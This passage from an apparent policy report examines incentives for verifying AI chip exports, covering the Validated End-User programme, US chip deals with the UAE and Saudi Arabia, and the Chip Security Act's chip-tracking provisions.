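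Gomes also suggests compliance consortia, modelled on the regional organisations that distribute internet addresses, in which smaller countries would share experts and equipment. Neoclouds could do the same. In the earlier example, a verification cost of $2 million a year came to 67 cents per GPU-hour for a provider with 500 GPUs. If ten such providers shared the whole cost, each would pay about 7 cents. Some of the work has to happen on site, however. If only half the cost could be shared, the figure would be

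($1,000,000 + $1,000,000 / 10) / (500 × 6,000 hours) ≈ 37 cents.

That is a large saving, but it still leaves the small provider far behind one with 50,000 GPUs.

Foreign buyers may care as much about who runs the checks as about who pays for them. Gomes proposes regional attestation authorities under bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN or Mercosur, so that a Brazilian or Malaysian operator would not have to report only to the US government or to Nvidia. Gomes worries that governments could use hardware controls for surveillance or to cut off competitors, and that a proprietary system could lock buyers into one supplier. The proposed safeguards include open standards, approval by several parties before anyone restricts a chip, public logs and rules that expire unless renewed. These might make customers more willing to accept verification, but BIS would have to trust the regional authority's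 results before giving anything in return.

Public money achieves the most when it is spent on development, which is a one-time expense. The $30 million that Ammann and Dalrymple want for a prototype is about the gross margin on 1,700 chips at Burga's price. The US government could pay that without restricting anyone's purchases, and the resulting design would remain available if export policy changed again. Funding the prototype would not give a neocloud a reason to keep the feature switched on, however. For that, the operator would need a continuing benefit, such as a lower price, a regular subsidy or faster approval of its next order.

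## Approved buyers: the Validated End-User programme and Gulf data centres

Under the Validated End-User (VEU) programme, which BIS created in 2007, foreign companies can earn faster access to controlled American goods. An approved company doesn't need a separate licence for each shipment, but it must pass a review beforehand and accept checks afterwards. The programme has run long enough to test whether a company that spends money on compliance can rely on keeping this access. The chip agreements the United States has made in the Gulf since 2025 are newer but involve far more money.

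### How a company becomes a validated end user

When an exporter applies for an ordinary licence, BIS reviews the customer, the product and the intended use, and it reviews them again for the next licence. In the VEU programme it vets the customer once, roughly like this:

1. The company, or an exporter that supplies it, tells BIS which products it wants, which sites will use them and for what.
2. A committee decides. King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program* lists its members as the departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce, plus other agencies as appropriate.
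3. BIS publishes an entry for the company. Exporters can then ship without a licence if the product, the name and the address all match that entry, as Nixon Peabody's *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization* (2024) explains.
4. The company keeps records, lets US officials review them and agrees to visits.

The regulations require a unanimous vote of the departments to admit a company to the programme, but only a majority vote to remove one.

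An approved buyer gains time and the ability to plan, though the goods cost the same. Both matter a good deal when a missing part can stop a production line or a finished data centre stands empty while officials review an application.

### Five companies and a critical audit

BIS named the first five participants, all in China, in October 2007. To qualify, a company needed a record of responsibly using dual-use items (products with both civilian and military uses), according to Export Law Blog (2008). FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program* reports that the programme still had five participants when the GAO reviewed it in 2008. Only three could receive semiconductor equipment and materials.

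Export Law Blog also relayed an Associated Press report that two of the five had ties to the Chinese military, including the chipmaker Shanghai Hua Hong NEC. If the report was right, the committee had either missed the ties or decided they did not matter. Any list of approved buyers can contain either mistake, so the checks after approval are important.

The GAO found those checks weak. According to eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*, licensed shipments required a check after delivery, but shipments under the programme did not. The companies had agreed to on-site reviews, but the Commerce Department had no agreement with China on how to conduct them, and a company's consent to inspection is of little use if its government can refuse the inspectors entry. The GAO recommended suspending the programme until the department had firm arrangements for checks. It also concluded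 that the programme had "yet to produce the advantages anticipated by Commerce" (The Washington Times, 2008).

BIS disputed the newspaper's account, saying that it had carried out site checks in China and was only trying to formalise the procedures, though it conceded that it might suspend the programme if it failed. Burns (2008), who reports this reply, also notes that China had a history of interfering with checks on licensed goods, so the problem was not unique to approved buyers.

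The programme survived, but members could still lose their status. In December 2024 BIS removed more companies from the programme and added 140 names to its list of restricted companies, both through *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024).

The GAO's findings show a trade-off that also applies to AI chips. BIS made access easier for approved companies by dropping some later checks, so it relied on one review that might go out of date. Location verification could reduce this problem for AI chips, though the semiconductor equipment of 2007 had nothing comparable. A server in a neighbouring country can time a chip's replies even if the host government keeps inspectors out. The host could still block the connection, but BIS would notice.

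### The version for data centres

BIS extended the programme to data centres on 30 September 2024. In *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024), it presented the change as a step towards a "trusted ecosystem" for advanced computing. Data centres in China and other embargoed countries could not apply. Approved data centres elsewhere could receive nearly everything they needed, including AI chips. The authorisation excluded one category of military items, according to WTTL's *Data Center Validated End User Program*.

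In return, operators had to put security measures in place. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) asked applicants about their physical and network security, their ownership and their customers, and required them to accept reporting duties and on-site reviews. The questions about customers went beyond whether the chips had moved and anticipated the remote-access rule of November 2026.

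No data centre is publicly known to have received Validated End-User status. Applicants had little time, because the AI diffusion rule of January 2025 introduced two new versions less than four months after the first. The "universal" version covered a trusted company's data centres in many countries, and the "national" version applied to a single country. The official notice *New BIS License Types* describes the universal version as a single authorisation for data centres that own their computing capacity.

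The rewards for approval would have been large. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calculates that a foreign company that met the strict security standards could have bought up to 320,000 H100-equivalents by 2027, which it expected to be about a year behind the frontier by then. That is almost 190 times the higher limit in Burga's plan for small orders. Trusted American companies could each have installed up to 7% of their computing power in any one of a broad group of countries, including the Gulf states.

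This was probably the clearest offer of access in return for security that any government has made to data centres, since operators could find out in advance what standard they had to meet and what they would get for meeting it. But an operator that began preparing its application in October 2024 would have seen the conditions change in January 2025 and BIS give up the diffusion rule in May. The offer didn't last long enough to show how many operators would have accepted the standards.

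### Samsung and SK Hynix lose their status

The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix need American equipment to make memory chips in China. Both had held VEU status for years, and in 2023 the Biden administration widened what they could import under it. On 29 August 2025 BIS announced that it was withdrawing the status. The formal notice, which BIS (2025) published on 2 September, covered three subsidiaries, including a former Intel plant in Dalian. SK Hynix had bought that plant earlier in the year (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*). The withdrawal took effect on 31 December, 120 days after publication.

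In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025), BIS called the programme a "loophole" and explained that licences would put the companies "on par with their competitors". BIS objected to the advantage the programme gave them, and did not accuse them of diverting equipment or refusing an inspection. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use preferential access as an incentive, since such access is meant to give companies something their competitors don't have.

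Ordinary licences were the official replacement. BIS was willing to license the equipment that the existing factories needed to keep running, but The Korea Times' *US to make it harder for SK hynix, Samsung to make chips* (2025) reports that it did not intend to license expansion. At the end of December, Reuters reported that the US government had given both companies annual licences for 2026. An annual licence restores much of the old convenience because the companies don't have to apply for every part. But they must reapply each year, and they can no longer assume that they will be able to expand their factories in China.

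Economists call this a hold-up problem. Once a company has made an investment that pays off only if its partner keeps cooperating, the partner can demand new terms, because the company cannot take the investment elsewhere. Samsung, for example, cannot move a factory out of China in 120 days. A company that foresees this will invest less or demand a larger reward for the risk.

Withdrawal does less damage to compliance spending, however. Most of what Samsung and SK Hynix stood to lose was in their factories, which they built to make memory chips rather than to satisfy BIS. Good records and trained compliance staff remain useful afterwards because the company needs them for licence applications. Similarly, a neocloud that installs location software and then loses its privilege has lost the staff time it spent, but it can still show the data to officials who ask for it later. The Korean case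 is therefore a stronger argument against relying on access to pay for new chip designs, which are expensive and take years to recover their cost, than against using it to encourage cheap checks.

### Chips for the Gulf

In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) signed an agreement on AI during a visit by President Trump. The UAE would invest in American data centres and align its security rules with those of the United States, according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*. According to early reports cited by EnterpriseAM, the country was expected to receive up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, up from 100,000 in the previous proposal. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. finally grants Nvidia license to ship AI GPUs to UAE* reports complaints from officials and legislators that Washington had raised the limit without asking for tighter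 security in return.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, thought the risk of diversion was easy to manage. He called for a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach, and argued that AI hardware was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National, 2025). He had a point about theft, since an inspector can count the racks in a building, but a count does not show who is using them over a network.

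The main Emirati buyer is G42, an AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Before the agreement, G42 had already agreed to remove equipment made by China's Huawei from its data centres, because Washington was worried about its ties to Chinese technology companies. EnterpriseAM describes this as part of a broader shift towards American partners after Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, and says that cooperation helped bring about the chip agreements.

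Microsoft obtained chips for its own data centres in the UAE before G42 did. The company reported in November 2025 that it had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under the Biden administration. It received licences in September 2025 for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, with what it called stringent technology safeguards. If Microsoft counted by processing performance, the new licences covered about 19,000 H100-equivalents.

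G42's turn came on 19 November 2025. The Commerce Department authorised it to buy up to 35,000 GB300s, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and gave the same allowance to Humain, an AI company that belongs to Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, describes the sale as a core part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy". At the earlier conversion rate for B200s, each allowance was worth at least 80,000 H100-equivalents. At the earlier server price, it was worth about

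35,000 × $37,500 ≈ $1.3 billion.

The department attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. US law generally keeps the contents of individual export licences confidential. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* had already listed the questions still open after the May agreement: what rights Washington would keep over the use of the chips, what compliance information it would receive, who could use the data centres remotely, and what penalties would apply.

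G42 said that its "Regulated Technology Environment" would govern the chips, and Dubai Eye's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip exports* describes this as a compliance framework approved under Commerce Department guidelines. The description leaves out whether the evidence comes from the chips or from G42's own staff, which is the most important point for verification. Locked doors, staff vetting and written reports could provide excellent security and still leave BIS relying mostly on the operator's word.

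### Delays and deliveries

Six months passed between the May agreement and G42's authorisation. Had G42 been able to rent out all 35,000 chips during that time at the H100 price of $2.40 an hour, it would have taken in about

35,000 × 3,000 hours × $2.40 ≈ $250 million,

before paying for the chips, power and staff. The figure is only a rough guide, because Nvidia could not have delivered every chip on the first day and the newer chips rent for more. But it shows why a large buyer might accept demanding checks to shorten the wait. If the checks cost $20 million a year, ten times the figure in the earlier example, they would add only about 10 cents to each GPU-hour.

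Most public figures are limits on what the buyers may import, and nobody seems to publish a running count of what has arrived. Microsoft's 21,500 A100-equivalents are the clearest exception. Much of the planned capacity depends on construction. G42 is building Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, and G42 (2025) called its November authorisation a "transition from planning to deployment". In October 2026 Humain announced plans for another 84 megawatts of Nvidia computing, including 50 megawatts for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

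Buyers that passed every check could still face other obstacles, including construction delays. In *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) expected companies to be slow to build in the region while the war with Iran continued, and noted that G42 had less talent and capacity than the big American clouds. In November, Hancock (2026) reported in *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk* that the turmoil at Nvidia might complicate the Gulf's plans further.

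### From licences to a list of names

The conditions on G42's chips lasted less than a year. On 10 July 2026 BIS moved the UAE into a more trusted group of countries and created a list of buyers there that no longer needed licences for AI chips. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), listed the UAE's government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI.

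| Date | Buyer | Authorised | Published conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Microsoft in the UAE | Equivalent of 60,400 A100s | Safeguards, without details |
| November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting, without details |
| November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 GB300s | Security and reporting, without details |
| July 2026 | G42 and Core42 | No set limit | Must become US companies by 6 April 2027 |
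| July 2026 | UAE government and eight US companies | No set limit | General limits on users and uses |

Other companies in the UAE can apply to join. Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary decides within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The VEU committee, by contrast, gives the Defense and Energy departments a vote. The new process is faster, but it leaves the decision to fewer and more political officials.

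The list also gives BIS less to verify. A VEU entry ties the approval to an address, but BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 740* (2026) gives no address for G42 or Core42, and a note allows approved companies to receive goods at any of their addresses in the UAE. The note mentions a different licence exception, so its effect on AI chips is not entirely clear. If it applies to them, a location check could confirm only that a chip was still in the country, because BIS would have no particular building to compare the chip's location with.

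BIS estimated that the change would mean 50 fewer licence applications a year, saving 25 hours of work and $950. The estimate covers only the time spent filling in forms. For a company that wants a billion dollars' worth of chips, the main financial benefit is avoiding months of waiting and the risk of refusal.

Leber and colleagues criticise the change because G42 can now buy chips "without the security conditions the Commerce Department had imposed on earlier shipments". The licences for those shipments had also limited Chinese companies' remote use of Emirati data centres, and those limits ended with the licences. The November remote-access rule seems to have restored part of this protection. BIS placed it in part 744 of the regulations, which it had said in July approved buyers must still obey. A data centre on the list would therefore still need a licence to supply Chinese companies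 with computing power above the new threshold. The rule does not seem to have restored restrictions on smaller customers, reporting duties or any other terms of the old licences.

Nvidia's tracking requirement for G42 could now be stricter than the government's if Nvidia treats G42 as a neocloud. Nvidia would then be bringing back some of the verification that the government had made a condition of access and since dropped.

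### What earned the access

G42 credited its approval partly to "world-class technology protection and compliance frameworks". *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026) reports that Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, likewise argued that the new status would strengthen AI security, and rejected some of the criticism as "inaccurate". Both companies have an interest in this explanation, but the Huawei case gives it some support. Replacing working equipment is expensive and annoys the supplier, and no surcharge for confidential computing has ever persuaded an operator to give up a major supplier. G42 would have had little reason to replace its Huawei equipment without the prospect of American chips.

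Soliman takes the optimistic view further and calls the November 2025 approvals a "blueprint" that other countries in the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia could follow to connect to American technology. If the terms were the same for everyone, companies in those countries could invest in security and expect chips in return. However, nobody has published the security conditions, so a company in Kenya cannot copy them, and what it can see of the approvals is mostly diplomacy.

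BIS's stated reasons for the July decision support the same conclusion. Its announcement, *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026), cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner and its support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the military campaign against Iran. In the rule, BIS adds that the UAE has invested over $1 trillion in the United States. BIS also praises the country's export controls and mentions that one of its officers is stationed there to help prevent diversion. But the rule reports no inspection results or tests of G42's systems, and it does not state how many of G42's chips anyone had checked.

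A comparison with Saudi Arabia helps to separate the causes. On the same day in November 2025, G42 and Humain received permission to buy the same number of chips, under requirements that the department described in the same words. Eight months later G42 no longer needed licences, while the July rule did nothing for Humain. There is no public evidence that G42 had passed better checks in the meantime. The visible change was the UAE's part in the war. Guancha's *美国“论功行赏”* (2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, describes dozens of Emirati air strikes on Iran, hundreds of intercepted missiles and help in keeping oil moving through the Strait of Hormuz. The comparison isn't perfect, because G42 had also promised to become an American company, and its compliance record, which only the two governments have seen, could have been better than Humain's.

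The UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and Tom's Hardware reported that later licences would depend on how those investments developed. According to Guancha's summary, a fund of Sheikh Tahnoon's had also paid $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company founded by the Trump family, four days before the inauguration in January 2025. Democrats in Congress likened the chip decision to a "pay-for-play" scheme. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that the discussions had not involved the Trump family or the company's executives. Nothing public proves that the investment affected the decision, but other buyers cannot rule it out, and a company that suspects its competitors of buying access has less reason to spend money on qualifying for it.

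American ownership is easier to justify than the other political conditions. The United States can subpoena, fine and prosecute a company under its own jurisdiction, so ownership can partly replace evidence from hardware. Leber and colleagues accept that turning G42 into a US company would give Washington more oversight, although they see no new security commitments from the UAE and no visible concessions over China or Russia. BIS applied the same reasoning in November when it exempted buyers with American parent companies. If regulators keep accepting ownership as a substitute for hardware evidence, foreign operators will have more reason to look for American investors than to install location checks.

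Verification therefore seems to have helped G42 qualify for its first chips, while diplomacy, investment and ownership determined how many it could buy and how soon the conditions ended. Access to chips is still the strongest incentive, judging by what G42 gave up for it, although in the UAE accepting checks eventually earned exemption from most of them.

### Whether a buyer can count on access

G42's exemption expires after 270 days unless BIS renews it or the company becomes American before then. Most large data centres take longer than that to build. Leber and colleagues think the decision may be vulnerable to changes in regional relations or in the leadership in Washington. Samsung's experience shows that a company can lose a privilege without doing anything wrong.

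A large buyer might invest in compliance anyway. Suppose that approval brings its chips online six months sooner, that a fifth of the rental income is profit and that qualifying costs $20 million. For 35,000 chips the head start is worth about $50 million, so the buyer comes out ahead if it thinks the privilege has better than a

$20 million / $50 million = 40%

chance of surviving until the chips arrive. The percentages and the cost are illustrations, but with stakes of this size even a fairly unreliable promise can be worth pursuing. A second order under the same approval would cut the break-even chance further.

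A small buyer, such as a neocloud with 500 chips, would lose money even if BIS guaranteed the privilege. It would gain only about $720,000 from the same head start, while compliance cost $2 million in the earlier example. Few companies of that size could negotiate their own terms with a Commerce Secretary.

Governments seem to be continuing with large, negotiated deals. Leber and colleagues expected Israel, Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states to ask for what the UAE had received. *Qatar's 300,000 AI Chips* (iFynx, December 2026), a post on a software company's blog, reported that Qatar could import up to 300,000 chips through 2028, two-thirds of them for data centres under American management. The US government had not published the terms, and the report needs confirmation from a stronger source. If the report is accurate, a Qatari operator outside the deal still cannot know which security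 measures, if any, would get it a share of the chips.

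## The Chip Security Act: when a legal duty replaces choice

Negotiated deals like those in the Gulf leave other buyers unsure what they would have to do to get chips. The Chip Security Act would instead require anyone exporting an advanced AI chip to have a reliable way to find out whether someone had diverted it. By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law, so a company considering location checks had to allow for the possibility that they would soon be mandatory.

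### Where the bill stands

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), on 8 May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the matching House bill, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026, according to its *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). In June Huizenga proposed adding a further revision, the *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

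Support grew after the Megaspeed affair. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, the day Huang testified before the committee, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

Five days later, a senior House Republican released the negotiated defence bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which runs to more than 4,000 pages. The Reuters report *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) confirms that the bill contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Two news digests, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026) and AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI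 Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), identify these requirements as the Chip Security Act.

On 9 December 2026 the Act was still a proposal. The House Rules Committee was due to take up the defence bill that day, after which both chambers had to pass it and the president had to sign it. Techkoll reports that Bloomberg expected Congress to adopt the new export controls within days, but also mentions fears that Congress might tie the defence bill to a temporary budget measure.

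The news reports do not give the negotiated text's deadline or permitted methods. The June amendment is probably the best guide to both, although the negotiators may have changed them.

### What exporters would have to do

Under the June amendment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether anyone had illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the department adds.

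The duty covers AI chips for data centres and the computers that contain them. It leaves out ordinary processors, network switches and all chips inside the United States. A contract manufacturer such as TSMC would be exempt unless it also designed the chips, so responsibility would fall mainly on designers, exporters and the companies that move chips around abroad.

The amendment gives four ways to comply:

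1. Someone audits or counts the chips periodically at the buyer's approved site.
2. A company with American headquarters, or one of its subsidiaries, periodically confirms that it can account for all its chips. Commerce can also accept such a statement from another company that it considers reliable.
3. The chip answers timed signals from a trusted landmark server, using secure software or firmware.
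4. The exporter uses another method, or a combination, that Commerce accepts as giving significant confidence.

The second option, which the bill calls an attestation, is a declaration by a company, not the signed statement that a chip produces. An American company would have to certify that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce would rely largely on the operator's word. The bill could therefore leave many chips without any technical check, although supporters describe it as a tracking mandate.

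Commerce could also set different requirements for different regions and companies. It might accept a declaration from an American cloud company in Johor but require timed replies from a Malaysian neocloud nearby. American ownership would then substitute for evidence from hardware, as it does under the November export rule.

The audits also have a weakness. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest operator could prepare for them. For example, an operator that had sold 200 of its 1,000 chips might borrow 200 from another company for the day. Inspectors could detect this by checking each chip's signed identity, but the bill does not require it.

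The Act would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad. Commerce could demand the information it needs from anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. Rehman regrets that the Act does not require the record, because such a record could later help verify an international treaty. Foreign buyers might find the record the most worrying part of the bill.

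### How the bill changed

The versions differ mainly in how quickly the government must act and how much discretion it has. The March column is based on the passages Rehman quotes from the committee's text.

| | Senate, May 2025 | House committee, March 2026 | Proposed amendment, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first checks | 180 days after enactment | One year | One year |
| What a check must establish | The chip's location | Whether the chip has reached a destination of concern | The same |
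| Limit on the duty | Techniques must be feasible and appropriate | The same, and "to the maximum extent practicable" | The same, and consistent with Commerce's own recommendations |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Mandatory within 180 days | Mandatory within one year | Commerce may require them |
| Deadline for studying stronger checks | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Stronger checks that Commerce finds appropriate | It must require them | It may require them | It may require them |

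The reporting duty changed more than the later deadline suggests. The May 2025 text would have required a licence holder to tell BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had a different user or showed signs of tampering. The March text would require a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be and a reasonable time for repairs had passed. That rule is better for catching smugglers, because a chip that stops responding would trigger a report. But in June the wording changed from a final rule that "includes" a reporting requirement to one that "may include" it.

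The *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), a draft replacement from July 2025, extended the first deadline from 180 days to one year. It also changed chips "outfitted with" a mechanism to chips "secured by" one, and added audits and company declarations to the examples of mechanisms. Because an audit can help secure a chip without being part of it, the new wording turned a product requirement into a choice of methods.

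Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines and calculates that stronger mechanisms might not be compulsory until about four years after enactment, compared with at most three years under the original May 2025 timetable. If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the June timetable would require a report on suitable mechanisms by late July 2027, draft regulations by late September and the first checks by the end of the year. The original timetable would have required the first checks by the end of June 2027.

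*H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate for the March version of the bill, projects that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. These employees would write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate does not include site inspections among their tasks, so companies would probably have to arrange and pay for the audits themselves.

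The office does not count the new licence conditions as a mandate on business, because exporters already need licences for these chips and the law contains no presumption that BIS will grant them. Its estimate therefore leaves out much of the cost to companies. The office counts only the duty of companies without licences to supply information on request, which it expects to cost less than $214 million a year.

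### The promise of larger shipments

The bill's sponsors also presented it as a way to sell more chips. The opening statement in the U.S. Senate text predicts that better detection of smuggling would allow "increased flexibility in export controls" and bring more partner countries "streamlined and larger shipments". Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act* repeated the prediction after the committee approved the bill.

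The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* makes the sound but limited argument that a government unable to track chips must either block sales to regions where smugglers operate or accept that some chips will reach China.

However, the prediction appears under the heading "sense of Congress", so it is an opinion and creates no legal duty. The operative parts of the bill only require Commerce to give advice. In the May 2025 version, Commerce would report after two years on any changes that might give secured chips more flexible treatment. The June amendment moves the first report up to 210 days, which is a real improvement for exporters, but Commerce could still recommend no change or ignore its own recommendations.

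The July 2025 draft contained the most concrete reward. Commerce would have developed incentives for stronger mechanisms, "potentially" including faster licence processing. G42's six-month wait shows how valuable faster processing could be to a large buyer. The June amendment still directs Commerce to develop incentives but no longer mentions licences.

None of these versions requires BIS to approve any additional chips, so a neocloud could not borrow against the promise. A binding promise would have to name a quantity and a standard, as Burga's quota did. The Congressional Budget Office even expects BIS to refuse more licences under the Act, though total exports could still grow if BIS refused a few suspicious buyers and approved bigger orders from the rest.

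### The dispute over feasibility and security

The chip industry's trade association, SIA, told Congress in March 2026 that the tracking requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In July 2025 SIA and other industry bodies had asked for a full review of feasibility and technical standards before any legislation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also objected that some location methods are easy to fake and that signal timing is often too unreliable to place a chip precisely.

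Supporters replied that the industry's argument was circular. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund noted that trade groups wanted proof that the checks worked at global scale but opposed the deployment that could provide it. Working prototypes already ran on H100s. Fleet Intelligence has since shown that companies can deploy the technology, though CSET's doubts about its reliability remain.

The two sides also had different products in mind when they argued about time and burden. Transformer reports that major changes to a chip's design typically take two to three years, which would make a 180-day deadline unrealistic, whereas IAPS thought that software checks using the keys already on the chips might take as little as six months. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy expected extra components, higher power use and slower processing. These burdens would be serious if the law required new hardware.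 However, the June amendment says it does not direct Commerce to require physical changes for location checks, and signed replies alone barely slow a chip.

The security objection is harder to dismiss. Any software that answers messages from outside can be attacked. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that a flaw could reveal the location of chips in sensitive American systems, or even let an attacker disable them, because designers sell the same models at home and abroad. An American owner could leave the location software off, because the June amendment exempts chips in the United States. A foreign hospital or defence ministry could not, unless Commerce allowed audits instead.

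The critics cite the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls and data. It had a built-in way for law enforcement to decrypt them. In 1994 a researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in this access system, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers that a location check reads no customer data and that the chip would keep working wherever it was. It also maintains that the Act forbids kill switches, but the Act would neither require nor ban them. Under the June amendment, nothing in the Act may be read as directing Commerce to require a mechanism that hinders the chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) The amendment also leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

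The critics had better grounds for alarm in May 2025, when the bill's original text required Commerce to study ways of checking workloads and of modifying "the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. The June amendment omits both studies, though Commerce could still examine any other method it considered appropriate.

On privacy, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion. But the Commerce Department could also run the system much more intrusively, because it would have the power to keep a record of every chip and its user. A foreign customer could not know in advance which approach the department would choose.

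### Whether distrust has cost any sales

The industry's strongest example comes from China, whose internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches. Transformer reports that the tracking legislation appears to have fuelled the authorities' concerns. Congress had not passed the bill, and no exported chip carried a mechanism that it required, so the proposal alone was enough to cause trouble for Nvidia.

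But the episode is poor evidence of how a buyer in Malaysia or Brazil would behave. The Chinese government was trying to build up domestic suppliers, which gave it a reason to cast doubt on American chips. The US government was also restricting Nvidia's sales to China at the time, so any orders Nvidia lost there after the summons could have had several causes. China is also the country that the tracking is meant to keep the best chips out of.

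The industry's main prediction is that Chinese companies would use the Act to compete for buyers in third countries. Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, writes in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that they would "market their products as tracking-free", so buyers would have to choose between better American chips and Chinese ones that seemed more private. As evidence, he cites some countries that are replacing American software with open-source alternatives or banning it from government use, and Chinese telecoms companies that sell sensitive systems to American partners.

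These examples show that governments sometimes act on distrust of a foreign supplier, but none involves a cancelled chip order. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy predicts a loss of market share but doesn't identify a cancelled order either. Replacing an office program is also much easier than replacing a cluster of Nvidia chips. In 2025 Huawei's chips were still far behind American ones in quality and quantity, as Transformer notes, so a neocloud that disliked tracking had few good alternatives.

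The Clipper chip remains the best evidence that distrust can ruin a product, although its buyers could easily get a phone without it. If Chinese suppliers catch up, buyers of AI chips will have a similar choice. To allow for this, the June amendment would have Commerce assess foreign competition every year and let it waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, conflicted with national security and left a problem that other export powers could not solve. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

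Nvidia's new condition for foreign neoclouds could produce better evidence than the Act, and sooner. If distrust matters, we should see some of those neoclouds reduce their orders or switch suppliers once the condition takes effect, while American neoclouds, which are exempt, carry on as before. A comparison of the two groups would have to account for the November export rule, which also treats them differently.

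### Voluntary action under threat

A company may accept a voluntary measure because it expects something worse if it refuses. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements: Good or Bad News for Environmental Protection?* (Kathleen Segerson and Thomas Miceli, 1998) models this behaviour for pollution, but the same logic applies to chips.

A regulator offers a company an agreement to cut pollution by an amount *a*. If they fail to agree, there is a probability *p* that the legislature will impose a cut of *m*. The agreement lets the company choose its own methods, so a given cut usually costs less than it would under the law. If *C*ᵥ is the cost of a cut under the agreement and *C*ₘ the cost under the law, the company accepts when

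*C*ᵥ(*a*) ≤ *p* × *C*ₘ(*m*).

Suppose a legal requirement to track chips would cost a company $10 million. If the company thinks the law has a 20% chance of passing, it will spend up to $2 million on a voluntary scheme that would prevent it. If it thinks the chance is 90%, it will spend up to $9 million. In either case, customers don't need to pay a premium, because the scheme saves the company from a larger expected cost.

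The regulator also has a limit, because it will refuse an agreement that achieves less for society, after costs, than the chance of a law would. Bargaining power determines where the agreement falls between the two limits. A strong regulator can push the company close to its maximum, while a strong company can agree to do much less than the law would have required. A weak threat also leads to a weak agreement. Segerson and Miceli also consider a subsidy instead of a threat, in which case the cost of raising public money limits what the regulator will offer.

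The model depends on several assumptions, and they fit the chip industry unevenly:

- **The agreement removes the threat.** In the model, a company that agrees is safe from the law. Nvidia could not obtain such a guarantee, because neither BIS nor a Senate committee can bind the whole of Congress.
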